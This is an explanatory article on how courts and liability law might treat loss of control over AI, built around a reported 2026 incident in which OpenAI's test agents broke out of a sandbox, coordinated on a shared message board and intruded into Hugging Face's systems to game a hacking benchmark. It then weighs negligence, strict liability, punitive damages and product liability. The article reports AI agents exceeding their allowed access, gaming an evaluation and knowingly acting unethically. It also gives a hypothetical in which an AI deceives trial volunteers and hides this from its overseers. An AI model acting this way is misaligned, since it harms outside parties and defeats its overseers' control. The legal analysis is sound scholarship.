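# Loss of control over advanced AI as a matter for courts and liability law

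## Loss of control and the law that courts would apply to it

Loss of control over an AI system is a situation in which the system acts outside the directions of the people responsible for it, and those people cannot, or for a time do not, stop it. When such a system damages someone's property or business, the victim may go to court for compensation, and a government may ask the court to halt the activity. The rules of liability are much older than the technology, and scholars, lawmakers and litigants disagree about which of them fit. Most of the argument so far is American. It concerns developers, the companies that train AI models, and deployers, the people or companies that put a model to work whether or not they built it. The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. (In law an "agent" is a person who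 agrees to act for someone else under that person's control. An AI agent is not one of those.)

The definition excludes some familiar kinds of harm. For example, a chatbot that helps a criminal at his request is not out of control, because it is still following directions, though from the wrong person. A system can also be out of control even if it can be stopped. In the best-documented case so far, the developer ended the tests within about a day of investigating the right alert, but until then it had not known that anything needed to be stopped. This matters in court because judges have long experience with people who could have prevented an accident but were not paying attention.

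Courts might treat loss of control differently depending on whether the system pursues its assigned goal by means its operators forbade, pursues a goal that nobody gave it, or is so far out of reach that nobody can stop it or tell whose it is. In the opinion piece *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil distinguishes misconduct in pursuit of an assigned task from misconduct in pursuit of a goal that the model acquired in training against its developers' intentions. He argues that if the law gave AI systems duties of their own, the developer could be liable for the first kind of misconduct but would probably escape liability for the second, because the model would be acting on its own agenda. This result is awkward because a model with its own agenda is more alarming. A system that nobody can stop or trace raises a more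 basic problem, because the victim has no one to sue and the court has no one to give an order to.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two long accounts of the break-in appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote its account after spending six days on OpenAI's premises.

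OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, the company switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

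The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other route would count as failure. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the given flaw cannot be exploited in roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some started leaving messages for one another in shared software that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's reviewers read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks but joined it anyway to help the group's research into cheating.

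The length of the intrusion depends on which event counts as its start. OpenAI dates the agents' first access to the public internet to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's own timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises, runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

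Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, and its security team cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system and acknowledged that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, unusual activity inside OpenAI's network triggered an alert. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face therefore had no known defendant for about a week after the attack ended. It might still have none if OpenAI had not followed up the alert or had kept quiet about what it found.

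A lawyer would find the weeks before the attack at least as interesting as the attack itself. According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to break out to the internet on 8 May. By 26 May agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw instances of it. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. They took the software offline and applied fixes over two days. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

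Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In its defence, it points out that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, different from the one it had just closed, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

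The known loss is modest. Agents ran code on 41 of the worker units in Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and, according to the platform's own count as reported by noze, got into five datasets of test solutions. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. The sums reported in the press do not measure this loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Clément Delangue, the platform's chief executive, asked for a $100 million commitment and the release of the agents' records, but that figure is a demand, not an estimate of damage. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

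Hugging Face thought the agents were pursuing their assigned goal by forbidden means. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it called the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers, but that too was a means to a passing score. Weil therefore treats the incident as misconduct in an assigned task.

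The fit is good, though not perfect. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the group would learn something, and that some took assignments from other agents. An agent that sacrifices its own score is no longer doing quite what OpenAI set it to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company's lawyers might cite that description to argue that the agents were acting outside the scope of their work.

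METR's review has limits that would come up at trial. OpenAI set the range of dates and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts too long for people to get through. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR can therefore describe what the agents did, but the detailed public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, still comes mostly from OpenAI.

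Other developers have had similar incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its Claude models had breached the systems of three companies since April, and that Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, that gave the model internet access, so a victim there would have at least two possible defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

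### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by a company can usually sue for breach of contract if they had a contract with it, or otherwise in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The most common tort is negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant has to show that each is more likely than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases.

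Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. People generally owe it to anyone their conduct might foreseeably injure, but American courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the loss is purely financial. Lawyers could dispute whether the cost of rebuilding servers counts as property damage or as purely financial loss.

Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. OpenAI's possible breaches include the choice to test with reduced safeguards, the 27 June advice to let the run continue, and the 7 July restart. Weil doubts that reducing the safeguards was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of finding out what a less constrained model can do. He also notes that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model, and that the defendant holds most of the evidence. But he wrote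 within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, a month before the company published its chronology of earlier escapes. The restart looks harder to defend than the design of the test.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it is closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless. American lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. If the defendant shows that the victim was also careless, courts in most American states will reduce the award. OpenAI could cite a shared account at Hugging Face that, according to noze's summary, had far wider privileges than it should have because of a configuration error.

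Foreseeability matters throughout, since nobody can take care against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor interviewed for The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, thinks OpenAI could still rely on the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. He said that showing someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

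Finally, damage means an actual loss of a kind that courts compensate. No one has a negligence claim over an escape that caused no such loss, however alarming it was. If California's figure of 80 is right, many of those episodes may support no negligence claim for this reason.

Negligence is liability for fault. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and damage but not breach, so the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. If it applied here, Hugging Face would need to prove that OpenAI's activity falls under the rule, that the agents caused the damage, and how much damage there was, but not that OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June.

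A claimant also has to choose which remedy to seek. Damages are money, normally awarded to compensate for harm that has already happened. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. To get an injunction, a claimant ordinarily has to show that harm is continuing or threatened and that money afterwards would not be an adequate remedy. A company with a clean-up bill will mostly want damages, while a state worried about the next escape will want an injunction. California has asked for an injunction and for civil penalties, which go to the state and need not match anyone's loss.

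### Why the AI system is not the defendant

Only a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and owe duties in law, can be a defendant. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently are not. An AI system therefore cannot own money to pay a judgment, and it would have no legal duty to obey a court order to stop.

The more important effect of AI systems owing no duties in tort is on their developers' liability. Weil points out that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrong even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person with perfect care. An AI system commits no tort for which its developer could be liable in this way. The claimant therefore has to show that the company or its staff were at fault, or persuade a court to apply a strict liability rule.

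According to The Indian Express, a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents those who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. They may still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility.

Delangue has said that he has no plans to sue, so the Hugging Face case may never produce a judgment on compensation. The legal experts consulted by The Indian Express expect most civil suits to turn on negligence. The other approaches that a court or legislature could take in the next case are these:

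- Strict liability for frontier AI development, with punitive damages for risks too large to insure, is Weil's proposal.
- Product liability would treat the AI system as a defective product, and Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah quoted in The Straits Times, points to the existing standard of care in product design as something judges and juries could use.
- Vicarious liability would make the developer answer for its AI system much as an employer answers for an employee, and bills in Rhode Island and New York come close to it by making the developer liable, however careful it was, for conduct that would be a tort in a human if no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent.
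- Contract is the route for companies that have already dealt with each other, which could include OpenAI, since it was a Hugging Face customer.
- Legal duties for the AI system itself would, on Weil's analysis, supply the wrong that is now missing and so open the way to the developer's liability.
- Computer-intrusion statutes, above all the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, have drawn the attention of several law firms, which warn that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program breaks in without a human's order.
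- Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, is among the grounds on which the California Attorney General is suing OpenAI.

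## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Someone who sues for negligence has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and American courts rarely accept "it should not have done this at all." Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil thinks the questions that courts leave out are the important ones for frontier AI (the most capable models of their day), because developers do not yet know how to make such models reliably safe. A company could follow every established practice when it should have waited.

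His proposal, first published as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would make developers strictly liable for harm from frontier models. They would also pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, if a model caused a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would be proportional to the catastrophe the developers had risked. Strict liability for AI would extend an old doctrine, but punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen would be close to a new one.

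### From burst reservoirs to explosives

The modern rule of strict liability comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal workings. The mill owner himself had not been careless, but the Court of Exchequer Chamber held him liable in 1866, reasoning that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, and Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

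Modern English law would give little help to a company hacked by AI agents from a sandbox, even though the sandbox resembles the reservoir over a mine shaft in *Rylands v Fletcher*. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured in an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003) it confined the *Rylands* rule to exceptional dangers and to damage to people's interests in land. Australia's highest court had by then abolished the rule as a separate basis for liability and left such cases to negligence.

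American courts went further, especially in blasting cases. In 1849, before *Rylands*, New York's highest court made a canal company pay for damage to a house that its blasting had showered with rock, without asking whether the company had been careful. Because the court treated the flying rock as a kind of trespass, owners whose houses cracked from the shock wave alone still had to prove negligence. The court abandoned that distinction only in 1969, in *Spano v Perini*. Judges extended strict liability without waiting for a legislature, which is encouraging for Weil, but they took 120 years to do it.

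The usual starting point today is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. State courts often adopt its rules but do not have to. Both the Second Restatement (1977) and the Third (2010) impose strict liability for an "abnormally dangerous activity", though they define the term differently. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies, as Weil explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

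### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. A court doesn't have to find all six, but it will usually require several. The factors apply differently to training a model, testing it inside the company and releasing it to the public.

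Two of the factors, which a court weighs together, are a high degree of risk and the likelihood that any harm will be great. The commentary to section 520 gives the example of a nuclear explosion, where the possible harm is so large that even a slight chance of it can be enough. Weil needs this reasoning because most of the harm that worries him would come from improbable catastrophes. The evidence of risk is strongest for internal testing. Agents have broken out of tests at several companies within a few months, so a judge would have evidence that escapes can happen, although the known losses are small. Training alone mostly creates a capacity for harm that appears later, when somebody runs the model. Public release exposes the model to far more people who might misuse it, but normally with the developer's filters switched on.

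The next factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, which Weil considers central to his case. OpenAI had written rules forbidding this sort of conduct and had trained its models to follow them, yet neither these measures nor the sandbox prevented the break-in. Weil argues that the category exists for risks that remain despite reasonable care. Henson (2024) makes a similar argument in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, on the ground that the creators of AI acknowledge that they do not know what it can do.

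The earlier escapes and missed warnings complicate this argument, because if OpenAI was careless, the incident is weaker evidence that reasonable care would have failed. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful handling would prevent such leaks and negligence law could deal with carelessness. A judge hearing the Hugging Face case would want to know whether OpenAI could have run its tests on machines with no physical route to the internet. If it could have done so at reasonable cost, this factor would favour OpenAI on strict liability but strengthen the negligence claim against it.

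Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how the court describes it. Blasting is uncommon because few people do it, no matter how many buildings depend on it. By that standard, training a frontier model and setting hundreds of agents to practise hacking are also uncommon, but talking to a released model is common.

Under Section 520, courts also consider whether the activity is inappropriate to its location. This factor made sense for reservoirs and dynamite, but it hardly applies to training in a data centre, or to public release, which has no location. A claimant could give it some relevance to internal testing by arguing that a network is the wrong place for hacking agents if a single software flaw could let them reach the internet.

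The last factor is whether the activity's danger outweighs its value to the community. This factor complicates Weil's argument in every setting. Developers, and sometimes governments, use tests with reduced safeguards to learn what a model could do if misused. Released models are useful to many people who have nothing to do with the harm.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement drops the questions about location and value. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil argues in his paper that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. He believes the evidence that the risk is highly significant is also good enough, but he calls recognizing any software project as abnormally dangerous "a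 substantial doctrinal innovation" and does not expect courts to do so by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

Weil may be too confident about common usage. The commentary to section 20 treats electricity transmission as common, even though only a few companies do it, because wires run to nearly every home. A developer could make the same argument about AI models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, is the most detailed reply to proposals of this kind. It adds that more and more companies will be able to build models with dangerous capabilities. That would weaken the claimant's case under section 520 and could end it under section 20, where common usage rules out strict liability altogether.

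The requirement of "physical harm" is a more immediate problem. The Third Restatement defines the term as injury to people or damage to land and tangible property, and Hugging Face's known losses were mostly cleanup costs. A court could accept that running hacking agents is abnormally dangerous and still find that the company had suffered no physical harm.

The tests fit internal experiments with autonomous hacking agents fairly well but public release badly. Ramakrishnan's strongest doctrinal point, which also concerns release, is that American courts have generally refused to hold the sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users, strictly liable under this doctrine. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's highest court refused to apply it to a gun maker because the danger lay in the gun's misuse. But a developer that runs its own agents on its own machines is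 the user, so Ramakrishnan's objection does not apply.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. Even if a model that can attack power stations by itself falls inside the line, it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code does, or one that finds them only in simple code. He thinks the models really differ in how much risk each carries and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which a negligence court would consider anyway. A rule for hacking tests would also need a line, but an easier one, because the judge would look at what the company did with the model and would not have to rank everything the model can do.

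A legislature could avoid most of these questions. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause. The institute says the law has always treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous, which is an overstatement if Weil is right that the doctrine has never covered software. Because the bill is limited to catastrophes, it would also do little for a victim with losses like Hugging Face's, and Weil wants developers to pay most for accidents of that size.

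### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan would oppose general strict liability even if the doctrine allowed it, because a developer that pays for all the harm its model does but captures only part of the benefit will withhold useful services. He imagines a model that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient then dies. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it may withdraw a service that on balance saves lives. Under negligence, it would pay only if it was unjustified in offering the service or in how it offered it.

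In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that governments should reward those benefits with grants, prizes or tax credits rather than by letting developers avoid compensating their victims. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because a heavily subsidised developer would still train its model to refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to write one.

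Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about chatbots and diagnoses. Loss of control is different because nobody outside OpenAI gained anything from the break-in itself, and a developer that became too cautious about letting agents attack strangers would deprive the public of little. The benefit at stake is the knowledge gained from tests. Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind discourages developers from looking for dangerous behaviour and reporting what they find. Strict liability for test accidents could lead a company to build better sandboxes or to run fewer tests.

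He would also let the jury infer that a developer was negligent solely from the fact that its model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face would then not have to reconstruct OpenAI's safety procedures from the outside. OpenAI could still win by showing that its precautions were reasonable, a defence that Weil's rule would not allow.

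### The tiger and the model

Weil often compares a frontier developer to someone who keeps a tiger. American law treats wild animals separately from blasting, but the principle is the same, and the keeper is liable for the harm the animal does even if the cage was sound. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth with people inside. The English judge accepted that this elephant was as tame as a cow but still held the circus liable, because elephants as a species are dangerous. A developer that defended itself by citing its alignment training would be in the same position as the circus. The comparison also lets a court rule on behaviour that nobody ordered without deciding whether the animal or the model intended it.

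The Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, would be a natural template for a statute on AI liability. It makes the keeper strictly liable for damage by an animal of a dangerous species, meaning one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and is likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. Both the owner and whoever has possession count as keepers, and a keeper whose animal escapes remains responsible until someone else becomes its keeper. Adapted to AI, these rules could make both developer and deployer liable, and losing control of a system would not by itself end the developer's liability.

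For other animals, the Act makes the keeper liable only if the animal had unusual characteristics that made the damage likely or likely to be severe, and the keeper knew of them. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts as the keeper's own. This rule fits the July incident well. Weeks earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, so it would not matter that senior people did not understand what was happening.

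AI models, however, are harder to classify than animals. An animal's species is easy to identify and does not change, but the same AI model can be a harmless writing assistant or a capable tool for breaking into computer systems, depending on its filters, its tools and its latest training. A statute would have to define the dangerous class by capability or by use, which raises Ramakrishnan's line-drawing problem again. The law of animals also assumes that keepers know how many animals they have. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that AI agents can copy themselves and set up further agents, and that some may have no identifiable user. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, thousands of people may possess copies, and it is unclear whether the developer still "keeps" any of them.

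A released model also differs from a tiger because much of the harm would come from people who deliberately used it to do harm, and the keeper's liability was not designed for that. Finally, one tiger can hurt only so many people, so its keeper can usually afford the damages or insure against them. Making him pay for each victim is therefore a workable way to encourage stronger cages. An AI developer may not be able to afford or insure against the damages, and Weil turns to punitive damages to deal with this.

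### How large the award would have to be

If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, and a large enough disaster would leave no court to award them. The developer therefore has no financial reason to make such an accident less severe if the damages would still bankrupt it. Weil would have courts impose punitive damages for that risk earlier, when the same flaw causes an accident small enough for the company to pay for.

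Suppose a developer deploys a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe costing $100 trillion and a 1% chance of causing an accident costing $100 million. The expected harm is $1 billion from the catastrophe and $1 million from the accident. Ordinary damages for the accident would make the developer bear only the $1 million. To make it bear the other $1 billion as well, a court would have to add punitive damages when the accident happens. Because there is only a 1% chance that the developer has to pay them, they would have to be $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion, which is 1,000 times the victims' loss.

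Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for a plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's actual loss, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. With a single possible accident, CP is $100 million and CT is $1 million, so the formula multiplies N by 100 and gives the same $100 billion. If many people sue, each gets a share.

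EP and EA adjust the award for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, which measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions that halved that harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. If that average was 0.5, an accident with an elasticity of 0.2 would bring an award of $40 billion instead of $100 billion. The adjustment directs the largest awards to accidents whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk.

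Weil's favourite example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each plaintiff $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in all.

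By Weil's own logic, a $2 billion award is enough only if the harm to the volunteers was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award should have been $20 billion. Weil's formula allows for this, since CT is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. He blurs the point when he says that estimating CT means finding out how much compensable harm the system has done.

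Small changes in the odds make an enormous difference to the award. This table keeps the 1% chance of a $100 million accident and the $100 trillion catastrophe, and changes only the chance of the catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected uninsurable harm | Punitive award needed | Multiple of the victims' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 |
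| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 10,000 |

The plaintiffs would receive far more than they lost, and Weil has suggested paying part of the money into a fund for AI safety.

### What the Constitution and the states allow

The first obstacle is state law, which generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, conduct Weil describes as far worse than ordinary negligence. A developer that had taken reasonable care would never owe them, so under present rules strict liability and punitive damages could almost never apply together. California, where OpenAI is based, requires clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. For a company to owe punitive damages, an officer, director or managing agent must ordinarily have taken part in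 the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards.

Hugging Face might have a better chance of winning punitive damages than Weil's general account implies, given what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. But a California jury might well refuse them if it believed OpenAI's account of how little its leaders had understood.

The Supreme Court has also set constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle claims against a customer after a fatal road accident. The Utah courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would survive. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's drug trial and 1,000 to 1 in the worked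 example. If a court limited the award in the worked example to nine times the loss, or $900 million, the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a risk worth $1 billion, and so would have almost no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

A later case, *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), may be even harder to get around. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit. It added that when courts consider potential harm, they should count only harm that might have happened to the plaintiff. Almost none of the people who would die in one of Weil's catastrophes would be parties to the lawsuit.

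Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent bases punitive damages on risks that never materialised, but *TXO v Alliance* (1993) offers some support for doing so. There the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim far more if it had worked. That defendant, though, was acting in bad faith and trying to inflict the larger harm on that same victim, whereas an AI developer does not want its model to cause a catastrophe.

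Weil would prefer a statute to a test case. In the AXRP interview he said that legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and give companies fair warning, which is part of due process. The Supreme Court compares punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar misconduct, so a legislature could also make very large awards easier to defend by setting very large penalties. But fair warning would not resolve the objection in *Williams*.

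Weil does not expect courts to adopt his proposal. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two leading scholars of law and economics, proposed much the same division long ago when they argued for scaling punitive damages to the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not follow them. Weil thinks one reason for this resistance is that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way of condemning bad behaviour and are uneasy about imposing them on a company that did nothing outrageous.

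### Guessing the odds

Jurors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Weil suggests they rely on experts, who could list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, the experts would estimate the probability that the model was capable of it and the probability that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harm across the list gives a minimum for N, since the list will be incomplete. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it at the time, and not raise its estimate just because something did go wrong.

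Both sides in the Hugging Face case could find support in the record. Weil allows that the risk may have been small, because all the evidence suggests that the agents had no goal beyond the benchmark. He adds that once OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and the sandbox had failed, this narrow goal was the only protection left. An expert for Hugging Face would ask how OpenAI could have known that the goal would stay narrow.

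Weil also argues that any safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a regulator has to make its estimate earlier and with less information than a jury does. He says jurors need not be accurate in each case, so long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This is a good answer when awards are small enough to collect. But a developer cannot pay more than it has, so an estimate ten times too low cuts its payment by 90%, while one ten times too high may not raise it much. Random errors would then leave developers paying too little, on average, for the risk they create.

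The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule, which would raise damages by a fixed formula based on how many danger signs from a checklist a system showed. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and doubts it would remove much discretion, since someone would still have to decide whether a system was, say, "self-improving". He would welcome a simple formula that tracked risk well, but does not think the technical knowledge for one exists yet.

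### If developers fix only the small accidents

A developer facing awards like these might concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula partly addresses this problem by raising the award as compensable accidents become less likely. If the developer in the worked example cuts the chance of such an accident from 1% to 0.1% and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award for an accident rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $1 billion. The developer can lower them only by reducing the catastrophic risk or eliminating compensable accidents altogether.

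This works only while the developer can pay. A court could award $1 trillion, but the victims would not collect it, so the developer's expected liability would fall as warning signs became rarer. Weil told AXRP that liability insurance currently tends to top out at about $10 billion, far below even the original $100 billion. Under his rule of thumb, if a technology produces 1,000 compensable accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times larger than the biggest award a company can pay, but if it produces only ten, the most extreme risks remain uncovered.

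A developer will take precautions before any of these accidents happen if it thinks they are likely and expects to pay for them. But it would not expect them from a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage. Weil sees no strong reason to think models will fail this way, but he accepts that nobody knows. If small accidents turned out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval for models, much as the United States does for new drugs.

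## Treating the AI system as a defective product

Product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect in something it supplied. The dispute is mainly about the product, whereas a judge deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous has to evaluate a whole line of work. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) considered product liability one of the most promising approaches to AI harm because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself.

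The idea also appeals to politicians. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said of AI agents that "at the end of the day, they're a product". According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he objected to companies claiming that their products are out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage. But Hawley would make companies pay for products they had built recklessly. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and victims don't normally have to prove it in product liability cases.

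### Judging behaviour without opening the black box

A common doubt is whether anyone could prove that a neural network is defective. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which opposes strict liability for all AI harms, describes such a network as billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reply that many legal tests do not require anyone to interpret those numbers. A court can compare what the product does with what a safer design would have done, and a company's conduct with what a reasonable company would do. The network's opacity is a serious obstacle only where liability depends on a state of mind or on how the system reached its decision.

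Treating the AI system as a defective product has an advantage in loss-of-control cases. Weil's analysis of legal duties for AI depends on whether a model was pursuing its assigned task or an agenda of its own, which may be very hard to establish. In a product case the claimant could skip that question, since a safe product would not break into a stranger's servers for either reason.

Abraham and Sharkey would apply product liability to AI only in some cases. They think the harder problem is whether AI should have one liability rule or several. American tort law has moved over the centuries from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and they would go the other way for AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a rule written by a legislature, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also reject treating all AI as a service or giving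 all of it the kind of immunity that websites have for what their users post.

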